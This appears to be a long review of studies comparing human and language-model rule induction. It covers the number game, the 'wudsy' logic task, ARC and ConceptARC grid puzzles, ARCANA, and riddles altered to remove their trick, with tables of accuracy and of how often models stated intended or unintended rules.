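Having to answer yes or no might have made o1-mini unusually cautious. But Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, still found that GPT-4's judgements were very different from those of Tenenbaum's eight participants when he measured the probability it gave to "yes", which allows for degrees of confidence. Ellis adds that this does not make GPT-4 wrong, since there is no correct answer to whether a program that accepts 60 should also accept 30.

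Language models can generalise from one example in other tasks. Language Log's *LLMs and tree-structuring* describes a 2025 *Nature Human Behaviour* experiment in which 372 people and several language models had to infer from one example which words to delete from a sentence. Both tended to delete whole phrases instead of arbitrary strings of words. Their trouble with single examples may therefore be specific to numbers, or to how the researchers asked about them.

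### Which objects are "wudsy"?

Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), researchers at Brown University, reached a more favourable conclusion about language models in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*. They used a different task, from an experiment that Steven Piantadosi and colleagues had run on people in 2016. The *Journal of Memory and Language* accepted the study for its February 2026 edition, according to The Debrief's *Large Language Models Rival Humans in Learning Logical Rules, New Study Finds*.

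The participants had to work out the rule that made an object "wudsy". They saw sets of one to five objects that varied in size, colour and shape, and picked the ones they thought were wudsy. They then learnt the right answers and moved on to the next set, with the earlier sets still visible. Each rule came with 25 sets, or about 75 objects, and about 22 people attempted each list of sets.

Of the 112 rules, 34 used only connectives such as "and", "or" and "not", as in "blue or small". The other 78 depended on the other objects in the set, as in "the only blue object" or "the same shape as a yellow object". The language models read descriptions such as "medium blue rectangle", together with the correct labels for all the earlier sets. The table gives the share of correct answers in the last quarter of each list, when a solver has had time to learn the rule.

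| | Rules about the object alone | Rules about the rest of the set |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma (7 billion weights) | 96.9% | 78.4% |
| Bayesian model | 99.4% | 88.1% |

The Bayesian model works much as in the number game, but its hypotheses are logical formulas, and it gives shorter ones higher prior probability. Piantadosi and colleagues built it to predict people's answers, but it learns many rules better than people do. Gemma's accuracy was closest to people's on both kinds of rule.

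### The rules GPT-4 gave

People and models may have used different rules even where their accuracy was similar. Loo and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4 to state its current rule before it labelled each new set. On the simpler rules, its labels matched its stated rule for 96 per cent of objects, so its stated rules were a good guide to its answers.

By the end of the list, GPT-4 had stated a rule equivalent to the correct one in 15 of the 34 simpler cases, compared with 28 for the Bayesian model. GPT-4's rules were often long. When the correct rule was "circle or blue", it gave "blue or (yellow or green circle)", which covers the same objects. When the correct rule was "blue or small", it gave "small triangle or rectangle", which agrees with only 70 per cent of the known labels.

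GPT-4 never ended with a correct rule when the answer depended on the rest of the set. Instead, it listed features of the objects that had been wudsy so far. For "the only blue object in its set", it gave "small blue rectangle or triangle", which agrees with 82 per cent of the labels and so comes close to being an unintended rule that fits the examples. For "one of the smallest", its list agreed with only 35 per cent. GPT-4's accuracy on these problems also fell from 73.7 to 68.7 per cent when it had to state a rule, so the stated rules may make it look less capable than it is when it only labels objects.

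Loo and colleagues suggest that people might build up long lists in the same way. They could not check this because, when Piantadosi and colleagues asked participants for their rules, the participants gave descriptions much vaguer than the rules they seemed to be using.

### Predicting people's answers

A good model of human learning has to make mistakes on the same objects as people. For each object, Loo and colleagues compared the probability a model gave to "wudsy" with the share of people who chose that answer. They then calculated R², the share of the variation in people's answers that the model accounts for.

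The researchers fine-tuned only about 2 per cent of Gemma's weights on people's answers to one list of objects for each rule, then tested the model on another list. They argue that comparing it with the Bayesian models is fair because those had also been fitted to human answers. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy of Gemma on the correct labels rather than people's answers.

| Model | R² with people's answers |
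|---|---|
| GPT-4, no fine-tuning (Ellis's test) | about 42% |
| Gemma, fine-tuned on the correct labels | 57.6% |
| Ellis's combined model | 81% |
| Gemma, fine-tuned on people's answers | 84.8% |

Ellis's combined model uses GPT-4 only to propose possible rules in English. Another program turns each rule into code, and the model then uses Bayes' rule to weight the proposals by how well they fit the labels and by a prior fitted to human answers. Ellis used only the first 15 of the 25 sets, so the lead of about four percentage points over this model may not mean much. The figure for GPT-4 may understate what a language model can do without fine-tuning, because Ellis's prompt led to much lower accuracy than Loo and colleagues obtained with theirs.

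The more informative control is a copy of Gemma fine-tuned on correct labels. It labelled 92.7 per cent of objects correctly but predicted people's answers much less well than the copy fine-tuned on those answers, so the match with people comes from more than just learning the rules. When the researchers left 20 of the 112 rules out of the data on people's answers, Gemma's fit on those rules was not significantly worse, so it had not merely stored how people respond to each rule.

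But the 20 rules shared their logical parts with rules in the training data. Fine-tuning on the 112 rules made almost no difference on two rules with a new part, "has the majority colour" and "has the minority colour", which people had learnt quickly in Ellis's experiment. Fine-tuned Gemma also stayed near chance on "the same colour as another object", which people learn well, though its predictions are good for most of the concepts in the experiment.

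Jake Russin, a researcher at Brown who was not part of the study, says in The Brown Daily Herald's *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find* (2026) that training a model to predict human language encourages it to imitate human thinking. Human-like answers could therefore come from principles that people and models share, or only from imitation. Fine-tuning on people's answers makes it harder to tell which.

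### Why the results differ

Bazigaran and Sohn used o1-mini without fine-tuning, while the best result in the Brown study came from a model fine-tuned on human data. Ellis's results suggest that training on human data matters more than the choice of task. In both the number game and the wudsy task, GPT-4 without fine-tuning predicted people's answers poorly, while Ellis's combined model predicted them well once its prior was trained on human answers.

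The tasks also provide different evidence. The number game gives players one to four numbers that the program accepts and none that it rejects. If the program accepts 2 and 8, nothing contradicts "even numbers", and a player needs the size principle or some other bias to prefer a narrower rule. In the wudsy task, people and models also learn which objects are not wudsy, and a single counterexample can eliminate a rule. After dozens of labelled objects, different biases are much less likely to produce different answers. Even in the number game, o1-mini came closer to the Bayesian model as it received more examples.

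The scores are not comparable either, because a divergence of 0.42 and an R² of 84.8 per cent measure different things, and only the wudsy task has right answers that make people and models more likely to give the same responses. The two studies do not conflict, because models without fine-tuning did not match people object by object in the Brown study.

### Correcting the Bayesian model

Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, studied both tasks with a small transformer. They first trained it on 100,000 rounds of the number game generated by Tenenbaum's model, until its predictions nearly matched that model's. They then fine-tuned it on people's answers to 178 of the 255 sets of examples and tested it on 51 others. The table gives the correlation with people's answers on these 51 sets, where 1 is a perfect match.

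| Model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Tenenbaum's model | 0.66 |
| Tenenbaum's model, prior refitted | 0.67 |
| Tenenbaum's model, prior and likelihood refitted | 0.78 |
| Network trained only on people's answers | 0.54 |
| Network trained on Tenenbaum's model, then on people's answers | 0.81 |

Refitting the prior hardly helped, even though Lake and colleagues could adjust the probability of each hypothesis separately. A single weight such as λ therefore captures only a small part of how people differ from the standard model. Refitting the likelihood as well helped much more. This adds to the doubts about the size principle but doesn't test it in isolation, because the refitted likelihood can also give some numbers within a hypothesis a higher probability than others.

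One set of examples was 66 and 78. There are 16 multiples of six up to 100 and 50 even numbers, so the size principle favours multiples of six by (50/16)², or about 10 to 1. Tenenbaum's model gave "multiples of six" a probability of 0.53 and "even numbers" 0.05. People mostly overlooked multiples of six, and the fine-tuned network's predictions corresponded to a weight of 0.46 on even numbers. The network's predictions also gave some weight to numbers ending in 6, although 78 does not end in 6. Tenenbaum's model could not produce this with any prior, because one contrary example eliminates a hypothesis.

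In the wudsy task, too, fine-tuning on people's answers moved the network towards simpler rules. When the correct rule was "the largest blue object in the set", for instance, people and the network often answered as if it were just "blue". This counts against Loo and colleagues' suggestion that people put together long lists as GPT-4 does. But Lake and colleagues described the network's behaviour using only hypotheses from the original Bayesian model, so they could have missed strategies outside it.

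People can also prefer a simple rule that their examples contradict. In another of Lake and colleagues' tests, 23 people learnt an invented language in which "dax" means red, "zup" means yellow and "dax blicket zup" means red, yellow, red. About 81 per cent of their answers to new instructions followed the intended rules. In about a quarter of the mistakes, they translated each word into exactly one colour, even though the examples they had mastered ruled this out.

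The network trained only on an artificial set of rules made far fewer mistakes, and only about a tenth of them were of this kind. Fine-tuning on answers from 166 other people taught the network to imitate this human mistake, but the share rose to 44 per cent of its errors, well above the human figure.

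## Grid puzzles solved by unintended rules

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a collection of puzzles on coloured grids that the computer scientist François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and in every pair the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids range from one cell to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. An answer is correct only if every cell matches the expected grid.

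Chollet wanted the ARC puzzles to depend only on ideas that are as close as possible to innate in people, such as objects, small numbers and simple spatial relations. When a simple combination of these ideas fits the examples as well as a complicated one, the simple one counts as the better description. The test therefore has an inductive bias, which determines which of the many possible rules is the intended one.

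People usually see the puzzles as pictures, but models usually receive them as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. If 0 is black and 1 is blue, a blue line across a black grid becomes a row of 1s between rows of 0s. The digits are arbitrary labels, but a model can treat them as numbers and apply a rule based on, for example, which colour has the larger digit. A person looking at the picture could not use such a rule.

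In 2023 Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Vikram Odouard and Melanie Mitchell published ConceptARC, a simpler set in the same format. It covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", "above and below" and "same and different". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, for a total of 480 tasks. The designers meant the puzzles to be easy for people, and varied the setting of each concept to test whether a solver could still use it.

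### Scores in 2026

Language models now solve nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the original ARC collection. The best program in a 2024 competition solved about 54 per cent of a hidden set, and an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then solved 88 per cent of a different hidden set. People averaged 64 per cent on a somewhat easier public set. A harder collection, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025, and the best entry in that year's competition solved 24 per cent of its hidden puzzles (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*).

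ARC Prize, the organisation that runs these tests, has since published much higher scores. Its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 scored 98.5 and 95.0 per cent on the same tests in September, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on it in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two very different scores for a version of GPT-6 in September, because ARC Prize used two *harnesses*, the programs that connect a model to the games:

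| Harness | What the model keeps between moves | Best score of GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | notes that it chooses to write down | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter | its earlier reasoning, condensed when it gets long | 99.9% |

The Standard harness treats every company's models alike, so it is better for comparing them. The Provider Adapter harness shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built. OpenAI had argued in July that these features matter. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had passed the first level on the official leaderboard, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

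By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize had listed six models or model families scoring more than 96 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, but it did not name the harness beside each score. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, scored 89.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 but only 2.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3.

A model can also make progress in these games without finding the rules. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined two earlier models that scored below 1 per cent. The models sometimes correctly identified what an action did but inferred a false general rule from it, or mistook the game for another one from their training. They also sometimes finished a level without working out the game's rules.

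### Asking for the rule as well as the grid

Cognitive scientists distinguish *performance*, what a solver does on a test, from *competence*, the ability the test is meant to measure. A solver can perform well without the competence by using an unintended rule, or have the competence but perform badly because it makes slips in applying the intended rule. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the two separately on ConceptARC.

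The researchers tested three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had one attempt at each task and had to give the finished grid and state the rule in words. In some runs, the models could also write and run Python programs. The human results came from the original ConceptARC study, in which people recruited online saw the puzzles as pictures, drew their answers with an editing tool and described their rules. The table gives the share of correct grids at medium reasoning effort.

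| | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | not tested | not tested | 73.0% | not tested |

On text without Python, o3 was slightly more accurate than people were on pictures. Claude scored only 60.2 per cent, partly because it often separated the rows of its grid in a way the instructions didn't allow. Counting those grids as correct raises its score to 72.5 per cent, about the same as people's. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, solved 14.6 per cent of the tasks on text.

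A member of the team then labelled each rule intended, unintended or, if it didn't fit the examples, incorrect, and another member reviewed the label. To check how much the labels depended on who assigned them, four people independently classified the same 192 rules. Pairs agreed on about 85 per cent of the rules on average, which is good for a judgement of this kind.

### Removing the top and bottom shapes

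In one task, each example contains several coloured shapes, and the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom ones. One person and Claude both wrote almost exactly that. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by their number of cells, break ties by the digit representing their colour, and remove the first two. This rule fitted every example, so Beger and colleagues classified it as unintended rather than incorrect.

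An invented grid shows how such a rule can fit. Suppose the grid has three shapes:

| Position | Cells | Colour digit | Place in Gemini's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Middle | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Bottom | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Gemini's rule puts the bottom shape first because it is the smallest. The top and middle shapes are the same size, but the top shape comes next because its colour number is 3 and the middle shape's is 8. The rule therefore removes the top and bottom shapes, as it should. If the top and middle shapes swapped colours, a person would see the same problem, but Gemini's rule would remove the middle shape and keep the top one. In the real task, the rule gave the wrong grid for the test.

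The third model, o3, proposed removing every shape of the smallest size. In the invented grid, this would remove only the bottom shape. The rule also failed to fit the examples in the real task, so it was incorrect.

In another task, the solver sees a row of colours and has to answer with the one in the middle. Claude and Gemini both took the least frequent of the digits representing the colours, sorted them in ascending order and chose the second smallest, or the only one if there was just one. This rule gives the right answer for a row such as 3 5 8, where each digit occurs once and 5 is both the second smallest and in the middle. It would also give 5 for the row 8 3 5, but the middle digit there is 3. Both models answered the actual test correctly, so anyone scoring only the grids would have credited them with understanding the concept of a centre.

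### Right answers from the wrong rules

The next table covers only the tasks for which each solver produced the correct grid. The models worked from text with Python available.

| Rule stated with a correct grid | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 72.7% | 72.4% | 80.3% | 74.0% |
| Unintended | 20.9% | 19.7% | 9.5% | 3.2% |
| Incorrect | 6.3% | 7.9% | 9.1% | 4.1% |
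| Missing or too unclear to classify | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 18.8% |

About 27 per cent of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 19 per cent of Claude's and 7 per cent of people's. Most of the difference between o3 and people was in unintended rules. Incorrect rules, which can still produce the right grid by luck, were only slightly more common for o3 than for people.

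Many of the unintended rules treated the digits that stand for colours as numbers. In a task about "above and below", o3 singled out a colour because its digit happened to be the larger one in both examples, when the real difference was its position. Other rules used a feature that coincided with the right answer in the examples. Claude was supposed to find the shape at the bottom of a pile of overlapping shapes, and chose the one that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This rule worked for all the examples because the other shapes covered parts of the bottom one, but it would fail if a shape higher in the pile had gaps of its own.

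Some rules were long procedures that fitted the examples without reference to any concept. To extract one copy of a repeated pattern, o3 removed the background cells, looked for the shortest repeating stretch in each row, and did the same for the list of rows. Another rule handled each example separately.

Some rules are hard to classify as intended or unintended. In a task about "inside and outside", Gemini changed a cell if it touched an empty area connected to the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues count this rule as a substitute for containment. But defining "outside" as the area connected to the edge is reasonable on a grid, and Gemini's rule fails mainly when a shape is thick enough to have cells that don't touch that area.

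The rules that accompanied wrong grids show why the models failed, which accuracy alone cannot:

| Rule stated with a wrong grid | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 9.4% | 5.8% | 29.6% |
| Unintended | 52.1% | 25.3% | 20.8% |
| Incorrect | 35.9% | 65.3% | 36.1% |
| Missing or too unclear to classify | 2.6% | 3.7% | 13.4% |

More than half of o3's wrong grids came from a rule that fitted every example but wasn't the intended one. Gemini mostly failed to find any rule that fitted the examples. Claude found the intended rule in nearly a third of its failures and seems to have made mistakes in applying it, although about a tenth of its wrong answers were correct grids in the wrong format.

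Weighting each column of the two tables by how often the model was right or wrong gives rates for all tasks. In this setting, o3 drew the correct grid about 21 percentage points more often than Claude, but each stated the intended rule in about 57 per cent of tasks. Roughly half of o3's lead came from applying the intended rule more accurately, and the other half from unintended rules that happened to give the right grid. Ranking the models by accuracy therefore exaggerates how much better o3 was at finding the concepts.

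All this assumes that a model's stated rule is the one it used. That needs checking, because Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 when it had added two numbers in another way. Beger and colleagues compared each stated rule with the grid that came with it. When the puzzles were given as text, the two matched in 92 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the rules describe the answers. It does not prove that the model followed the same steps internally, but a model that had used the intended rule would probably not have described a far more complicated one.

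### Images: the right rule but the wrong grid

When the models received the puzzles as images, their accuracy collapsed, but their rules were better than their grids:

| Images, with Python | Stated the intended rule | Drew the correct grid |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 40.0% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.5% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.4% | 6.9% |

Gemini found the intended rule in about four times as many tasks as it answered correctly. Without Python, o3 drew only 5.6 per cent of the grids correctly, but its results imply that it stated the intended rule in about 30 per cent of the tasks.

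The models often misjudged the size of the grid, put a shape slightly out of place or confused colours. Beger and colleagues found such visual errors in 49 per cent of o3's answers, 60 per cent of Claude's and 77 per cent of Gemini's. More reasoning effort hardly helped o3 with images unless it could also use Python, which let it analyse the picture with standard image-processing software.

Accuracy therefore understates how well the models find concepts in images and overstates how well they find them in text. Beger and colleagues cite other studies in which image-reading models also seemed to have more trouble with vision than with reasoning. Those studies used Bongard problems, in which the solver has to say what distinguishes two groups of drawings.

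### How far the comparison with people holds

No person received the puzzles as digits, and people given only digits might also have noticed that one digit was always larger than another. Beger and colleagues accept this, but reply that observers often conclude from a model's good score on the text version that it reasons with humanlike concepts, and the unintended rules show that this doesn't follow. The reply is sound about test scores, but it leaves open whether models and people would still tend to use different rules if they received the same input.

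The published percentages for o3 allow a rough check. The last column of the next table shows what share of the rules that fitted the examples were unintended.

| o3, medium effort | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Unintended share of fitting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 55% | 28% | 34% |
| Text, with Python | 57% | 29% | 33% |
| Images, with Python | 40% | 19% | 32% |
| Images | 30% | 6% | 16% |

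When o3 had only the image, the share of unintended rules fell by half. When it could also use Python, which can turn the image back into numbers, the share was almost as high as with text. This suggests that the digits cause many of the unintended rules. The evidence is not conclusive, because o3 found a fitting rule for far fewer tasks when it had only the image, and these may have been the tasks where the intended rule was most obvious.

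The record of people's rules is also incomplete. For nearly 19 per cent of the grids people got right, the rule was missing or unclear, and the original study didn't collect rules for wrong grids. If all the unclassified rules were unintended or incorrect, the share of people's correct grids with such rules would be 26 per cent instead of 7, almost the same as for o3. That is very unlikely, since 91 per cent of the rules that could be classified were intended. But vague descriptions may well hide some unintended rules, and people made other valid choices when they solved letter strings.

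People's rules mentioned objects and shapes more often than the models' rules did, and cells, rows and numbers less often. Beger and colleagues call this comparison preliminary. One would also expect this difference if people described pictures and models described tables of digits, so it adds little to the classification of the rules.

Models often gave a different class of rule when they repeated a task. The researchers ran each model three times on 48 of the tasks, without Python. The rule fell into the same class all three times in only 54 to 56 per cent of cases, though the overall percentage of rules in each class hardly changed from run to run. The results therefore show how often a model uses unintended rules, but not that it has a fixed way of solving a particular task.

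The three models date from 2025, and the researchers did not run them at the highest reasoning effort. They did not classify the rules of any model that now scores above 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, so the 27 per cent figure should not be applied to those models.

### Replacing the digits with symbols

If a model solves ARC puzzles using the arrangement of the colours, changing the characters used for them should not matter. In a preliminary test, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits that stand for the colours with symbols, such as an exclamation mark for 0 and a question mark for 1. They gave both versions of the puzzles to GPT-5.2 at medium effort, running each twice.

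| Public puzzles | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, first run | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1, second run | 80.8% | 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2, first run | 22.5% | 16.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2, second run | 23.5% | 13.5% |

The researchers conclude that training on ARC puzzles has made models such as GPT-5.2 overfit to the digits that usually encode the grids. The models may also have used numerical shortcuts that would fail if symbols replaced the digits. Either explanation would mean that the models' usual scores overstate how well they solve an unfamiliar version of the same puzzle.

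Symbols could also make the puzzles harder because a model may split rows of punctuation into tokens differently from rows of digits, which would make columns harder to line up. GPT-5.2 was also certainly trained on far more tables of numbers than of punctuation marks. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would be a better test, because it would disrupt any remembered colour code without changing the format. Even with symbols, GPT-5.2 kept more than four fifths of its accuracy on ARC-AGI-1, so most of its correct answers did not depend on the digits.

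### Poor scores and the missing input

Poor performance can also mislead. In 2024 Gendron and colleagues tested language models on reasoning tasks that included ARC, and concluded from the low scores that language models are not abstract reasoners. Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2025), in *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?*, repeated the tests with one of the same models, the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. It solved 1 per cent of the ARC puzzles. On simplified intelligence-test matrices with eight possible answers, it was right 12.9 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing.

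A few scores differed widely from the original ones. On one task, Gendron and colleagues had reported 0 per cent and the repeat gave 21.8 per cent. Yun and colleagues attribute this difference to the program that extracted the answer from the model's text. But the scores were still poor, and Yun and colleagues accept that the unmodified model did not perform well on these tasks.

They then fine-tuned only the embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers, and left all the later layers as they were after pretraining. On the matrices and on a task about which objects switch on a light, the model did about as well as one with all its layers fine-tuned, and it sometimes reached a perfect score. The later layers must therefore already have been able to carry out the necessary steps when given input in a suitable form.

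This is a good reply to the claim that low scores prove a lack of ability, but it has limits. ARC itself remained difficult even after fine-tuning. The researchers attributed this to the puzzles' complexity and length, as three quarters of them took up more than 2,000 tokens. The model also needed many training examples of each task, while the tests are meant to measure whether a solver can infer a rule from a handful.

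The embedding layer had also learnt something fairly superficial. After fine-tuning on matrices with a single shape in each panel, the model needed only 80 examples to do about as well on matrices with several shapes as a model trained directly on 8,000. But it had nearly the same advantage when the researchers had shuffled the answers in the earlier training, which left no logic to learn, so most of the benefit came from adapting to the tokens.

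A version with pictures supports the view that models often fail on perception. Yun and colleagues left Llama 2 unchanged and trained a small image-reading network to supply its input. On the task with the light, where guessing is right a third of the time, the results on new pictures of the familiar kind were:

| Input to the unchanged Llama 2 | Correct |
|---|---|
| Descriptions in words | 26.4% |
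| Whole pictures, through a trained network | 75.8% |
| Pictures already cut into separate objects, through a trained network | 95.5% |

The same language model went from below chance to nearly perfect when the form of its input changed, and the change from whole pictures to separate objects shows how much its performance depended on finding the objects. On different tasks that involved learning invented words from pictures, this method succeeded with words for colours and numbers but stayed at chance with words for spatial relations. Better input helped the model use abilities it already had, but it apparently lacked the ability to learn words for spatial relations.

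### Does a high cost mean search?

A solver can also reach the right grid by generating many candidate rules, testing each on the examples and keeping one that fits. If the search can run long enough, it does not need to favour the rules people prefer. Beger and colleagues suspect that models do something similar when they produce the longest unintended rules, which seem to appear when a model has run out of simpler rules to try.

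Developers have built explicit search into their systems. Chollet and colleagues name the *refinement loop*, in which a system writes a program for one puzzle and repeatedly improves it, as the main theme of ARC research in 2025. ARC Prize therefore compares scores with the cost per task, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* argues that true intelligence requires solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources".

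By that standard, models are still behind people. GPT-6 Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost $18,817. Even if the run had covered all 135 games in the series, the cost would be about $139 per game. People in ARC Prize's own tests received less than $18 for each game they attempted, including the bonus for finishing it.

But cost is only indirect evidence of search, and other results from the same tests suggest that Astra did not rely on it. With the Provider Adapter harness and the highest reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96 per cent of the levels, and about half as many on average. A player that found the rules by trying everything would need more actions than people. ARC Prize had expected models to need more, and now thinks that once a leading model has understood a game, it plays about as efficiently as a person.

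Counting actions doesn't rule out that the model searches in its reasoning between moves. In a third harness, where Astra could run its own code, it wrote search programs for individual games. People who took the test had no such tools. People also consider several rules before settling on one, so using search would not by itself distinguish a model from a person. The rule the search stops at matters more, and a high score identifies that rule only if the rules give different answers on the test grids.

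### Melting ice and threaded rings

ARC puzzles rely as little as possible on knowledge of the world. *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) instead bases 200 grid puzzles on everyday things and physical processes. In one puzzle, teal cells represent ice, red cells hot water and blue cells cold water. Ice melts only where it touches hot water, and both become cold water covering the same total number of cells. Other puzzles show rings on a column, candles burning down on a cake or the outline of a cat.

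Each rule can also be stated in terms of cells, so solvers don't need the physical idea, but it makes the rule much easier to guess. When several rules fit the examples, the designers counted the one they thought most natural for people as correct. For example, in a puzzle with a clock, "turn the hour hand by 90 degrees" and "turn the pointer on the right-hand dial by 90 degrees" can both fit, and the designers chose the rule about the hour hand.

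Eighty undergraduates gave 1,659 answers. At least six people were assigned to each puzzle, and each person had one attempt at it. Four models each had 12 attempts per puzzle, half with text alone and half with pictures as well, and the researchers counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded. One researcher graded all the answers by hand. The right-hand column also includes answers that clearly follow the intended rule but have one or two wrong cells.

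| | Exact answers | Small slips accepted |
|---|---|---|
| People, one attempt | 58.4% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.3% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.2% | 43.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 18.7% | 24.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.2% | 8.6% |

The models did worse than people even though they had extra attempts. The difference between the columns measures one kind of execution error, and it is largest for Gemini, which lost about 14 percentage points through small slips. GPT-5.2 has a large lead over Gemini on these analogies when answers must be exact, but the lead shrinks by nearly 60 per cent when slips don't count.

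Chen and colleagues also asked what each puzzle represented. On puzzles based on pulleys, Gemini always gave a suitable analogy and solved 67 per cent, while GPT-5.2 never gave one and solved none. People who named a suitable analogy were also more likely to answer correctly, but the correlation was only moderate (0.39). Some people recognised the object but made mistakes on the grid, and others got the grid right without recognising anything.

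One puzzle represents Kepler's second law, which says that the line from a planet to the Sun sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Only one of six people solved it. A solver could also find the answer without thinking about planets, by noticing that the number of purple cells stays the same. The researchers call this puzzle a little far-fetched, and failing it may show only that someone has forgotten their school physics.

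The human lead is more convincing on puzzles about animals and water, where the models were especially weak. On puzzles that mainly require moving cells precisely, some models equalled or beat the average person. Each model used its default amount of reasoning, which may have lowered some of their scores. The models tested are also older than those with the highest ARC scores. GPT-5.2 solved less than a quarter of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in Beger and colleagues' test, so its ARCANA results are weak evidence of how GPT-6 would perform.

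Chen and colleagues then built a system that deliberately looks for analogies. Gemini 3 Pro proposes what a puzzle might represent and moves on to related ideas, GPT-5.2 turns each idea into a program, and the system checks the programs against the examples. When a program fits, Gemini judges whether a person would find its result on the test grid natural, so the system rejects some rules even though they fit the examples. The system solved nine of 17 puzzles, after an average of about two rounds of revision, but the sample is small and most of the puzzles were chosen because the models had rarely or never solved them.

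## Riddles and word problems with a changed detail

Famous riddles and school arithmetic problems appear all over the web, so a language model may have memorised their answers. As with logic puzzles and sums, changing a detail can make the memorised answer wrong.

The answer to the riddle "Which of the following is the largest? Circle, square, or triangle?" is the triangle, because the word has the most letters. In an altered version, the choices are a tiny triangle, a medium circle and a large rectangle, so there is no trick and the answer is the large rectangle.

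A solver who still answers "the triangle, because it has the most letters" is giving the stock answer to the famous riddle, which suggests memorisation. The answer is wrong even as wordplay, because "rectangle" has nine letters and "triangle" has eight. A solver who answers "the rectangle, because it is the longest word" has counted the letters again, looking for a trick where there is none. This is a form of generalisation, because the solver applies a strategy for riddles to a question that doesn't need it.

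### Thirty riddles with and without the trick

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. They gave both versions of every riddle to nine models, ten times each, and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. They also recruited 100 adults through Princeton University. Each person answered three original and three altered riddles on paper, with a short explanation and no time limit.

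In the table, an *inventive* answer relies on a trick or an unusual interpretation. The figures for models are estimates adjusted for differences in difficulty between the riddles, while those for people are plain percentages.

| | Original riddles, correct | Altered riddles, correct | Altered riddles, inventive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 30.1% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 91.1% | 3.4% |
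| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.8% | 48.3% | 63.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.5% | 46.6% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1% | 43.5% | 68.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 84.4% | 38.0% | 63.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 61.6% | 37.3% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion weights) | 80.4% | 51.5% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion weights) | 80.1% | 53.4% | 41.8% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | 11.6% |

The plain percentages for the models are slightly less extreme. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 34.6 per cent of the altered riddles correctly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 86.0 per cent. Average accuracy across all nine models fell from 84.9 per cent on the original riddles to 50.7 per cent on the altered ones. People did much better than the models on the altered riddles. Across both versions, the models averaged 67.9 per cent and people 65.8 per cent, so a combined score would have hidden this difference.

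### Which answers count as correct

The researchers had planned to accept only one answer to each riddle, or one type of answer if the riddle was open-ended. While scoring, they found that some riddles had other valid solutions, so for their main results they also accepted listed alternatives. This raised people's score from 36.7 to 50.5 per cent on the original riddles, but only from 77.4 to 80.5 per cent on the altered ones. The contrast between people and models remained under both scoring methods.

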